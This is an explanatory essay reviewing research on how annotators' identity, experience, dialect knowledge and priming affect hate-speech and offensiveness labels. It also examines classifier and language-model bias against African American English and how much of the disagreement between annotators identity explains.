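Goyal and colleagues see the activists' judgment as expertise that comes from their identities and lived experience, but it could equally come from study. Activists have usually read and argued about racism or sexism for years, and some don't belong to any group that suffers from it. Waseem also put feminists and antiracists in one category, although someone with long experience of sexism may have none of racism. Anyone who calls the amateurs' extra labels mistakes is also assuming that the activists were right, and other researchers have found biases in expert-labelled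 data, including against African American dialect.

According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), crowd workers without training tend to look for keywords, which could explain the amateurs' extra labels. That may be why Davidson and colleagues' workers labelled the "redskins" tweet hate speech. An activist would probably have recognised it as part of the campaign against the team's name.

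*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a competition to detect sexism, reported an extreme version of the same problem. Seven crowd workers from a pool of 176 labelled each of 200 posts whose correct labels the organisers had already settled. The majority vote was correct for 96% of the sexist posts but only 4% of the others. The crowd called nearly everything sexist, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 96% and its d′ was 0.

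The organisers then recruited and trained 19 women, whose majority vote was correct for 96% of the 200 posts. On the 57 sexist posts, they chose the right category of sexism 84% of the time, compared with 28% for the crowd. The women may have done better because they had experienced sexism, because of the training, or both. Telling these explanations apart would require at least two more groups, untrained women and trained men. The crowd probably included many women, which suggests that being a woman was not enough to produce the higher accuracy.

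These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that targets of abuse are stricter. Kumar and colleagues' participants reported how toxic they personally found a comment, while Waseem's annotators judged whether content was racist or sexist. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it may upset a reader who has been called that name, even if the reader knows the post is not racist.

### Three Black volunteers out of 24

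Some researchers infer experience from race. Reyero Lobo, Mensio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Ground Truth in a Low-labelled Data Regime*, studied Spanish-language tweets that 24 volunteers had labelled as racist or not for a data competition. Only three of the volunteers were Black, so the researchers concluded that most of the group might have no experience of racism.

The labels were very unreliable. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.01. Of the 5,672 messages, 59% had only one label. Some volunteers saw the same message twice and gave it contradictory labels. One such message reported the killing of an eight-year-old servant girl in Pakistan for letting parrots escape, and ended with a sarcastic welcome to Europe.

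Reyero Lobo and colleagues trained language models on these labels and got the best results when they counted disputed messages as racist. They suggest the volunteers were too permissive, perhaps because so few were Black, and support including annotators from groups that suffer racism.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The volunteers chose "racist" for 4,229 of the 8,870 labels that gave a definite answer, or 48%, and nobody knows what the figure should have been. The F1 score improved only slightly, from 0.848 to 0.868, and counting disputed messages as racist probably made a high score easier to get, because it increased the number of racist messages to find. The competition's test set contained only 59 messages.

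The researchers report no comparison of the three Black volunteers' labels with everyone else's. Even that comparison would not settle whether experience of racism affects labelling, because several of the quoted messages concern Moroccans, Pakistanis or Venezuelans, and a Black volunteer in Spain may have no more experience of prejudice against Moroccans than a white volunteer.

### A conversation before labelling

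Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) argue in *Activating the Annotator* that having a relevant experience is not enough, because annotators may not think about it while labelling. Annotators work quickly, and the usual instructions encourage them to apply a category and move on. The researchers therefore tested whether a guided conversation before labelling could bring such experience to mind.

They wrote 30 posts, ten each on immigration, religion and gender. Each post had to sound like an ordinary opinion and contain no slur or threat. It also had to echo arguments used by people hostile to a group, so that someone who had experienced that hostility might read it differently. One immigration post was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

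The 104 participants, all living in the United States or Canada, were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid research. Half had a background that made experience of the topic likely. For immigration, these were people who had migrated, and for religion, members of a minority faith. For gender, they were women and anyone who was non-binary or not heterosexual, and the comparison group was heterosexual men.

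Sixty participants had the conversation and 44 did not. Those in the conversation group went through these steps:

1. They described their connection to the topic.
2. They read a short story about a public dispute. In the immigration version, rival groups gathered outside a town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants.
3. A language model asked them up to five questions about their lives, each building on something they had said. Its instructions listed seven areas to explore, including class, language, race and disability, without naming them to the participant.
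4. A model turned the answers into a first-person account averaging 174 words. Participants reviewed it and could reopen it while they worked.
5. They rated ten posts on one topic from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). For each post they also explained their rating in at least 50 words and rated how relevant their identity or experience felt.

The control group skipped the story, the conversation and the written account, and described their connection to the topic only after labelling. The question about harm is slightly different from asking whether a post is offensive, toxic or hate speech.

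The conversation raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = 0.029). If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had the conversation would have the higher average about five times in eight. The conversation also raised the average rating for how relevant participants felt their identity or experience was, from 2.94 to 3.35. Selecting people by background raised perceived relevance too, but made no significant difference to harm ratings (p = 0.61).

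| Average harm rating | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Background made experience likely | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Background made experience less likely | 2.68 | 3.08 |

The increase was larger among people without the selected background, who were less likely to have relevant experience (0.40 points against 0.28), although the researchers do not report a test of the difference. The participants' explanations suggest a possible reason. In a sample of 24 participants, people without the selected background mentioned at least one of the seven areas of experience in 10% of their explanations if they had not had the conversation, and in 48% if they had. They often drew on parts of their background that the selection had ignored. For example, heterosexual men explained their readings of posts about gender by their class or the region where they grew up.

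### Experience brought to mind, or a hint about what to say

Munir and colleagues conclude that experience behaves like a state that a task can activate, rather than a fixed attribute. The rival explanation is a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. People who have just spent several minutes discussing their own lives and a bitter public dispute could easily think they are supposed to find harm in the posts.

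Munir and colleagues' main reply is that a hint should push everyone in the same direction, as training does, but the conversation made labels more varied. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives a post the same label and 2.32 bits when all five labels are equally common. Average entropy rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. Ten posts had more raters in the conversation group than in the control group, which tends to raise entropy, but this would account for only about 0.02 bits of the increase.

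The reply is weaker than it sounds, because not everyone responds to a hint. Suppose ten annotators would all call a post ambiguous. If five of them respond to a hint by switching to "likely harmful", the entropy of their ratings rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though nobody has drawn on any experience.

The agreement results are also mixed. Krippendorff's alpha fell overall but rose slightly for the immigration posts, which more than half of the participants had rated.

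| Posts | Raters without / with conversation | Alpha without | Alpha with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 20 / 36 | 0.082 | 0.096 |
| Religion | 12 / 12 | 0.103 | 0.001 |
| Gender | 12 / 12 | 0.130 | 0.031 |
| All | 44 / 60 | 0.111 | 0.066 |

All these values are close to chance. The researchers expected that, since they wrote the posts to divide people, but agreement this low has little room to fall.

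The posts purely about gender provide better evidence against a simple demand effect. Their average harm rating hardly changed (2.94 without the conversation and 2.88 with it), but participants felt that their experience was much more relevant, and the entropy of the ratings rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. Some people apparently became stricter and others more lenient, which a general push towards finding harm would not produce. For the posts purely about religion, however, the average rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same, as one would expect from a demand effect. Only six posts were purely about gender and six purely about religion, and 24 people rated them.

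The written explanations support both readings. Annotators relied on their own experience, membership of a group or familiarity with a kind of argument in 21% of explanations without the conversation and 51% with it. But the conversation also gave participants an account of themselves to repeat, and two of the 12 in this part of the sample ended all ten explanations with the same sentence. Explanations with no trace of the written account were not significantly more likely than those of control participants to rely on such grounds.

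Five of the 12 accounts that the researchers checked also contained something that the conversation did not support, such as an added emotion. Half of the 12 conversations consisted mostly of short, general answers. An annotator who reads such an account before labelling may be responding partly to what the model generated as typical of someone like them, rather than to their own experience.

The finding that selection by background had no effect is just as uncertain. Across both groups, people with the selected background rated the posts about 0.13 points more harmful than the others. With only 104 participants, the study had a sizeable chance of missing a true difference as large as the one the conversation produced. The selection was also crude, because it relied on identity for religion and gender, and seven of the 52 people in the comparison group said they had direct personal experience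 of the topic. The result is therefore a warning against using background as a substitute for experience, but it does not show that experience affects ratings only once someone prompts it.

It is also unclear which part of the procedure raised the ratings, because the control group had no story, no conversation and no written account. Munir and colleagues were still adjusting the conversation while they collected the immigration data, and they call the study preliminary. A follow-up could ask some annotators to talk about an unrelated part of their lives and give others a stranger's account to read. If either group's ratings rose as much, the annotators' own experience of the topic would not be the cause.

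For now, the safest conclusion is that what annotators do just before labelling can change their labels. This matters whichever explanation is right, because a project that adopted this procedure would get somewhat higher harm ratings from the same people. Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use it to manufacture the labels they want. None of the 30 posts was about Black people, so the experiment did not test whether recalling racism would change ratings of anti-Black posts.

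### Reflecting while labelling

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to reflect during the task instead of before it. Thirty crowd workers listed their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained why.

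Some participants noticed things they had missed. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then reconsidered because it asked for native English speakers, which would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly well. Others recognised the limits of their experience. One white man said he sometimes found it hard to relate to what ethnic minorities go through.

The tags were less informative than the explanations. One participant objected that the beauty advertisement might make people on low incomes feel excluded, but tagged the passage with her gender. A dataset that kept only her tag would have recorded the wrong reason. The advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" pleased a Black woman who was unhappy with her skin and annoyed a white woman who felt it called her ugly. Both women were reacting from personal experience, not quite judging whether the text was fair.

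The study had no control group, so nobody knows whether participants would have changed their minds on a second reading anyway. The texts were not hate speech, and Arzberger and colleagues analysed what people wrote rather than testing whether ratings changed. Their study is useful mainly for showing what annotators can report about their own reasoning and how doing so burdens them.

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues describe nearly the opposite approach in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*. Their "awareness reminders" tell workers that a topic is controversial and ask them to watch for bias from their own opinions. These reminders suit prescriptive annotation, while Arzberger and colleagues' method suits descriptive annotation. Combining the two would leave annotators unsure whether to use their experience or set it aside.

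Reflection can also be unpleasant. In follow-up interviews with five participants, one man said that recalling parts of his childhood made him emotional, and a white woman described feeling guilty about her advantages. Some participants wrote as little as they could, and one explained a choice with just the word "Women". The task took participants an average of 32 minutes, though it covered only two texts. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for difficult or high-stakes judgments.

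## What the annotator knows about the speaker's dialect and race

An annotator's background can help them interpret a text, but it cannot supply facts that the text leaves out. Most annotation tasks show only the words, without the author's name, photograph or earlier posts. Annotators have to guess who is speaking and to whom, and a wrong guess can make a friendly remark look abusive.

Many speakers of African American English (AAE) would understand "I saw his ass yesterday" to mean "I saw him yesterday." Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, describe a related use of "ass" that only adds emphasis, as in "some random-ass bar." They also note that "You're a fool" is often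 banter in African American communities, although white readers may take it as an insult.

Whether a reclaimed slur is friendly depends on who said it and to whom. The n-word spelled with a final "-a" can be a warm greeting between Black friends and an insult from a white stranger. An annotator can learn what "his ass" means from a short note on grammar, but needs to know about the speaker and the listener to judge a greeting like this.

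Facts about a speaker other than race also matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2021 test of a widely used toxicity scorer on tweets by prominent American drag queens. The scorer rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

### Which tweets annotators called offensive

Sap and colleagues first checked whether existing labels were related to dialect. They used roughly 25,000 tweets that Thomas Davidson's team published in 2017 and almost 100,000 that Antigoni-Maria Founta's team published in 2018. Neither collection records the users' race or dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated dialect from each tweet's words, using a model that another team had built from 60 million tweets with known locations. That team had matched the locations to census data to find which words were typical of areas with many Black or many white residents.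 The model gives the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE).

This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 tweets and 0.35 with "abusive" in the 2018 tweets, accounting for about 18% and 12% of the variation. Its correlation with hate speech labels was much weaker, at −0.06 in the 2017 tweets and 0.14 in the 2018 tweets. The 2018 figure fell to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets containing the n-word with a final "-a".

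The correlations could arise even if every annotator understood AAE perfectly, because of how the researchers collected the tweets. Davidson's team searched for words on the Hatebase list, which includes "bird", "charlie" and "yankees". A tweet about the New York Yankees could enter the collection, and annotators would rightly label it "neither". If AAE tweets mostly entered because they contained swearwords or reclaimed slurs, while other tweets often entered because of words like "yankees", fair annotators would call a larger share of the AAE tweets offensive.

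Sap and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. In December 2018 they collected Perspective API's toxicity scores for both datasets and for 100,000 random tweets. The scores' correlation with AAE was 0.31 in the 2017 dataset and 0.45 in the 2018 dataset, but only 0.06 in the random tweets. AAE is rarer in random tweets, which would lower the correlation somewhat even if Perspective were just as biased against the dialect. Still, the higher correlations in the two datasets are a poor guide to the size of the bias on ordinary tweets.

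Some annotators probably did misread AAE, however. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) point out in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that 48% of the workers who labelled the 2018 tweets were in Venezuela. Many of them may have had little contact with any American dialect.

### What classifiers learned from the labels

Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets not used in training. For each label, the table gives the false positive rate, which is the share of tweets without that label that the classifier wrongly marked as having it.

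| Training data and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2018 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifiers also made the opposite mistake with white-aligned tweets, which use words typical of white areas. The classifier trained on the 2018 data passed as harmless 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% of the AAE tweets with those labels. A platform using it would delete too many harmless AAE posts and leave up too many white-aligned posts that are hateful, abusive or spam.

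The 46.3% false positive rate comes from a small and unusual part of the data. The same classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets overall, so its total error rate was only 5.7%. Both rates are possible only if no more than about an eighth of the tweets had a label other than "offensive". The false positives probably also include some tweets that were not harmless, because they were labelled as hate speech and the classifier put them in the offensive category.

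The researchers then ran the classifiers on tweets collected for other purposes. The one trained on the 2017 data gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. On 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American participants and 13.5% for white participants. The smaller gap makes sense because many African Americans do not use AAE in every tweet, or at all. Treating either gap as bias requires assuming that the two groups' tweets were equally offensive, which Sap and colleagues do openly but could not check.

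Better labels might not remove the problem. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. For example, if 90 of the 100 AAE tweets in the training data are abusive, a classifier can score well by treating "finna" ("about to") as a sign of abuse.

### Five datasets, one of them labelled by activists

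Davidson and colleagues asked whether the bias was limited to a few datasets. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets and compared the predictions for 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote AAE with those for 14.5 million tweets by users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The table shows some of the estimated shares.

| Who labelled the training tweets | Predicted label | AAE users | White-aligned users | Ratio |
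|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Crowd workers, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Crowd workers, 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Crowd workers, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Researchers, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Researchers, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Activists, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
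| Activists, 2016 | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |

Zeerak Waseem compared these activists, who were feminists and antiracists, with amateurs. A classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged tweets by AAE users as sexist twice as often, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may have biases similar to those of academics and crowd workers. The classifier showed no gap for racism, but this is not reassuring because it predicted racism for only about one tweet in 1,000, and the examples of racism it was trained on were mostly anti-Muslim.

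However, the sexism result is weak evidence about the activists themselves. Many of the sexist tweets in the collection they labelled were about an Australian television programme, so they may have judged very little AAE. The classifier had to apply what it learned from this collection to a quite different kind of language.

Word choice also explains much of the gap. The word "bitch" appeared in 1.7% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.5% of the others. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing it, the activist-trained classifier flagged 34.9% of the AAE users' tweets as sexist and 29.0% of the others, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2.0. If the word is sexist whoever uses it, some of the original gap is correct, but if women can reclaim it, many of the flags are errors.

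For tweets containing the n-word with a final "-a", the gap in hate speech predictions reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 labels flagged 57.8% of AAE users' tweets as hate speech and 64.5% of the others. The surrounding words evidently gave it some information about the speaker, but not nearly enough, since African Americans typically use this spelling innocuously.

Both 2019 studies used the same word-based estimate of dialect, which may exaggerate the gaps. If a swearword counts as a sign of both AAE and abuse, the two measures will be related partly because they both count that word.

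### Telling annotators about the dialect or the author

To see whether missing information affected people's labels, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets from the 2017 and 2018 datasets. They collected five ratings of each tweet in each of three conditions, using different workers each time:

- In the control condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet.
- In the dialect priming condition, 143 workers also saw which dialect an AI system had assigned to it.
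- In the race priming condition, 81 workers saw the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. For an AAE tweet, the task described the author as "likely Black/African American".

Workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are the results for AAE tweets:

| Question | Condition | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
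| Offensive to anyone | Control | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Offensive to anyone | Dialect priming | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Offensive to anyone | Race priming | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you | Control | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| Offensive to you | Dialect priming | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |
| Offensive to you | Race priming | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |

Both kinds of priming significantly reduced the share of AAE tweets that workers thought could offend anyone. When the researchers counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both conditions. Race priming appears slightly stronger in the shares because more workers chose "maybe". Only race priming significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether the tweets offended them personally, from an average of 0.33 to 0.25.

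These effects are large enough to matter for a dataset. Among 1,000 AAE tweets, dialect priming would change about 94 answers from "yes" to a milder answer on the question of whether the tweet could offend anyone.

### Better understanding or a hint

Primed workers received more than a dialect or a race. They also read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with the suffix "-ass" and the n-word with a final "-a" as harmless examples. The race priming instructions also included worked examples, one of which was a Black author's tweet about getting "my black ass handed to me" in a basketball game, marked as not toxic. The natural interpretation is that workers understood the tweets better once they knew the dialect, but this extra guidance may also have influenced their ratings.

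Workers might therefore have given lower ratings because the researchers had more or less told them to. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the researchers asked a descriptive question but supplied part of a prescriptive rule. Combining the two may be a sensible way to run an annotation project, but it does not show how much the dialect label alone would have affected the ratings.

If workers had learned that "his ass" means "him", they should have found the tweet less offensive personally, as well as rating it less offensive to others. But dialect priming lowered their personal ratings only slightly, and the change could have been chance. Many workers may have kept their own reaction and changed their estimate of other people's. Personal ratings also had less room to fall, though, because they started lower.

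About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers' wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced their answers. A white worker who has just read that the author is probably Black may hesitate to call the tweet offensive even if it is a real threat. Understanding the dialect better would lower ratings of harmless sentences such as "I swear I saw his ass yesterday," which the researchers used to illustrate the task, but the wish not to seem prejudiced would also lower ratings of real threats in AAE.

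The experiment could not show whether priming improved annotators' understanding or only made them more lenient, because it had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive. Fluent AAE speakers could provide one by sorting the tweets into harmless and abusive beforehand. If priming then lowered ratings of the harmless tweets but not the abusive ones, it would have improved understanding. If it lowered both equally, it would only have made annotators more lenient. It would also be useful to include a group of annotators who receive the note on grammar but nothing about the author.

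*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites the priming result as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. The result supports that claim, since the same tweets received different labels, but it does not show that the primed labels were correct.

### Annotators who speak the dialect

An annotator who speaks AAE doesn't need a note explaining its grammar. But not all Black annotators speak AAE, and in Sap's later research, Black and white annotators rated the AAE posts about equally offensive. Dorn and colleagues therefore recruited annotators by fluency as well as race. Three African Americans who spoke AAE and nine people who did not rated emotions such as anger and joy in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of the dialect.

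Annotators who did not speak AAE relied significantly more than AAE speakers on features involving profanity, including the "his ass" construction, and saw more disgust in tweets with many dialect features. Mistaking emphasis for hostility would produce this kind of error.

More surprisingly, AAE speakers saw more anger in these tweets than the other annotators did. Fluency therefore does not simply make annotators more lenient, and it may help them notice real anger that outsiders miss. However, only three annotators spoke AAE, so one person's habits could have affected the results considerably. Rating emotion is also different from rating offensiveness, since a tweet can express anger about a bus delay without offending anyone.

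### Showing annotators a name and a face

A cleaner way to test the effect of the author's race is to attach the same words to different authors without commenting on what the words mean. Thomas Davidson did this with 1,854 US adults in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025). Each participant saw 15 pairs of invented posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to violate a policy on hateful conduct. The name, username and profile picture on each post showed whether its author was a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman, a white man or an anonymous user. Davidson varied the slur, the topic and the number of likes independently.

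According to *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, a preprint about the same project, GPT-4o's judgments of racist language and reclaimed slurs depended on the speaker's race, much as human annotators' judgments did. This supports the idea that annotators use the speaker's race when they know it, even without being told that a word is harmless.

The policy may have encouraged them a little, since it expressed particular concern about abuse that silences "those who have been historically marginalized". Participants also had to choose one post from each pair, so their answers show which post they considered more serious, but not whether they would have preferred to remove both or neither.

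The words in the posts probably remained the main cue. Participants typically took 11 seconds to decide, but about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one. Davidson interprets the delay as a sign that people compare the slurs first and turn to other details when the slurs don't distinguish the posts.

### Reclaimed slurs within a community

Annotators who know who is speaking still need to agree on what that speaker may say. Chance and colleagues had annotators judge slurs against their own groups. For the n-word and the slur against gay men, annotators tended to want fewer posts reported as hate speech when they supposed that the author belonged to the group. The supposed author made less difference for "bitch", perhaps because people of all kinds now use the word casually.

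The annotators disagreed about how the slurs were used, as well as about which posts to report. Agreement was highest on whether a use was derogatory, but Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.19 for the n-word, 0.27 for the slur against gay men and 0.33 for "bitch". Annotators also judged whether a slur expressed pride in the group, friendship within it, or neither. They were unanimous on only 3% to 7% of posts, and in nearly all of those they chose "neither".

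Alpha was −0.06 for whether to report n-word posts by authors who are not Black. This is one of the lowest values, but it may not reflect much disagreement. Alpha can be near zero even when annotators nearly always give the same answer, because chance alone would then produce high agreement. If two annotators each chose "report" for a random 95% of posts, they would agree on about 90% of posts (0.95² + 0.05²), yet alpha would be about 0. The researchers interviewed two of the n-word annotators, and both thought that only Black people should use the word, so this group may have agreed on a simple rule for authors who are not Black.

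This is less certain for speakers inside the group, where the rule is more complicated. Part of the difficulty is deciding who is inside. One transgender interviewee did not feel entitled to reclaim the slur against gay men because they saw it as a word for gay men who are not transgender. A dataset that recorded both transgender people and gay men as "LGBTQIA+" would treat this interviewee as an insider. The meaning of other posts depended on different facts about the speaker. One used the British slang word for cigarettes, which an American might read as the slur.

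Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' judgments with Perspective API's scores for attacks on identity. For each post, they took the difference between the score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. The table shows the average absolute difference.

| Slur | Author supposed to be in the group | Author supposed to be outside it |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
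| Slur against gay men | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective had no information about who wrote each post, and it gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. These scores were close to those annotators wanted for outsiders and far from those they wanted for Black authors. Annotators were much more lenient than Perspective toward one post that used the word to express amazement that somebody had "DOUBLED DOWN".

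The 21 annotators imagined an author without seeing one. Their answers show that a few members cannot speak for a whole community, but are not enough to estimate how divided each community is. The answers also weaken the case for inferring race from dialect in a live moderation system. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it would support surveillance. Even a correct prediction would leave many of their annotators' disputes unresolved.

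### Giving the dialect to a language model

Many projects now use language models as annotators, so it matters whether priming affects them too. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put AAE tweets in categories such as hate, abuse or racism at a higher rate than tweets in standard American English, and wrongly flagged more of them. The rate for AAE tweets went up when the researchers added the dialect to the prompt, whereas priming lowered ratings in Sap and colleagues' experiment with people.

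Stereotypes may explain the increase. According to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, researchers gave language models short sentences in AAE and in standard English and asked what the speaker was like. The models described the AAE speakers in overwhelmingly negative terms. Naming the dialect in a prompt could strengthen such associations. People make them too, and in an earlier experiment, listeners judged speakers more criminal when they gave an alibi in AAE. The advice about harmless words, rather than the dialect label, may have made the human workers in the priming experiment more lenient.

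In studies of real tweets, AAE and other tweets may differ in content as well as dialect. Törnberg (2026) avoided this problem in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* by writing 20 short messages in both AAE and standard English, keeping the meaning the same, and asking 19 models about them. All but one model called the AAE versions toxic more often than the standard versions, by an average of 9 percentage points, and all 19 called them angry more often, by an average of 15 points.

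These averages come from only 20 pairs, so they may depend on the particular messages. Each AAE version also combined several dialect features. The models date from before April 2026, and newer ones may do better. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that larger models were less likely to change a hate speech label because of the speaker's identity. It also found that dialect features within a text changed labels more often than an explicit statement of the speaker's identity.

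Models can use information about an author sensibly in some settings. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) found that larger models rated invented posts much as people did, although biases remained, particularly in smaller models. The posts came with names and faces and varied mainly in their slurs, so a model could do well on them and still misread AAE grammar. Before adding dialect information to a model's instructions, a project could test matched pairs such as "I saw him yesterday" and "I saw his ass yesterday" with and without that information, and check whether the gap between their scores narrows or widens. The test should also include real threats in AAE, because a model that gave lower scores to everything in the dialect would also narrow the gap.

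## How much of the disagreement identity explains

A difference between two groups' average ratings can appear in every repeat of a study and still be little help in predicting how any one annotator will rate a text. In Sap and colleagues' larger study, Black annotators found anti-Black posts more offensive than white annotators did, with a standardised difference (d) of 0.30. Even if the two groups were equally large, race would explain only about 2% of the variation between people.

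### From a gap to a share of the variation

The 2% figure follows from the definition of variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, so their variance is also 1. The two group averages are d apart, so if the groups are the same size, each lies d/2 from the overall average. The difference between groups therefore adds a variance of (d/2)², or d²/4, to the variance of 1 within them. Its share of the total is

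(d²/4) / (d²/4 + 1) = d² / (d² + 4)

When the average ratings of two equal-sized groups differ by 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30), group membership explains 0.09/4.09, or 2.2%, of the variance in ratings. If the ratings are bell-shaped and equally spread out in both groups, a random member of the higher-rating group will give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

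The gap in Sap and colleagues' study was 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Someone who guessed the overall average for every annotator would typically be wrong by about 0.87 points. Guessing the average for each annotator's racial group instead would reduce the typical error to about 0.86.

The table applies the same formula to the larger gaps Nelson found between Black and white students, again assuming equal group sizes.

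| What people rated | d | Variation explained by race | Chance that a random Black participant gives the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of anti-Black posts (Sap and colleagues) | 0.30 | 2% | 58% |
| Racism in isolated incidents (Nelson) | 0.8 | 14% | 71% |
| Racism in systemic cases (Nelson) | 1.4 | 33% | 84% |

A d of 1.4 is very large by the standards of psychology, yet it leaves two-thirds of the variation within the groups.

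Small gaps between groups still show up reliably in research because averages vary much less than individual ratings. With a d of 0.30, the average rating of 100 people from the higher-rating group will exceed that of 100 people from the other group about 98% of the time. But predicting a single annotator's rating from their group would be little better than chance.

Attitudes explain more of the disagreement than race does. Racist beliefs accounted for 26% of the variation in the same ratings (r = −0.513). Knowing an annotator's score on the racist-beliefs scale would reduce the typical error in guessing their rating by about 14%, compared with 1% for knowing their race.

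The 2% and the 26% are shares of the variation in annotators' average ratings over five posts, and they would probably be smaller for single ratings. Suppose annotators' general strictness has a variance of 1, and their reactions to particular posts, together with slips, add a variance of 2 to each rating. Averaging five ratings divides the second variance by five, so the averages have a variance of 1.4, while ratings of a single post have a variance of 3. If the effects of race and racist beliefs are the same size for every post, the 2% falls to about 1% and the 26% to about 12%.

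The share also depends on who is in the sample. In Sap and colleagues' mostly white sample, race explained about 1% of the variation instead of 2%. If only 5% of the participants had been Black, it would have explained 0.4%, even with no change in how people read the posts. A low share can therefore mean that a group is small or that its members' views are similar to everyone else's.

### Three ratings of the same tweet

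Martinez (2024), in *Analytic Racecraft*, directly measured disagreement within racial groups in three studies with a total of 1,211 participants. *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) describes two of them. In the first, Martinez recruited 368 people in the United States who identified as Black, Latino or white, and kept the 306 whose answers were reasonably consistent. The second repeated the study with 301 people.

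Participants read tweets about two of Donald Trump's policies, the wall on the Mexican border and the ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Some tweets called for violence against immigrants, and others used coded political language about immigration and national security. Participants rated how racist each tweet was from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely) and rated the whole set three times.

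Martinez then used variance component analysis, which divides the variation in ratings according to where it comes from. The calculation is easiest to see with two people and two tweets:

| | Call for violence | Call to secure the border |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 |

The overall average is 6. The four components are:

- **The tweet.** The first tweet averages 8 and the second 4, so each is 2 points from the overall average. Squaring 2 gives a variance of 4. This component measures agreement, because it reflects what the raters saw in common.
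- **The person.** Ana averages 7 and Ben 5, each 1 point from the overall average, which gives a variance of 1.
- **The person's reading of that tweet.** If only the first two components mattered, Ana would give the tweets 9 and 5, and Ben would give them 7 and 3. Each actual rating is 1 point away from these figures, which gives another variance of 1.
- **Noise.** This is inconsistency in one person's ratings of the same tweet.

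The tweet accounts for two-thirds of the total variance of 6, and the other two sources account for a sixth each. With only one rating per tweet, nobody could tell whether Ana sees more racism than expected in the border tweet or pressed the wrong key. If she gives it a 6 on three separate occasions, the rating reflects a stable reading, but if she gives it 3, 6 and 9, much of the variation is noise. Martinez's participants rated everything three times so that stable readings could be distinguished from noise.

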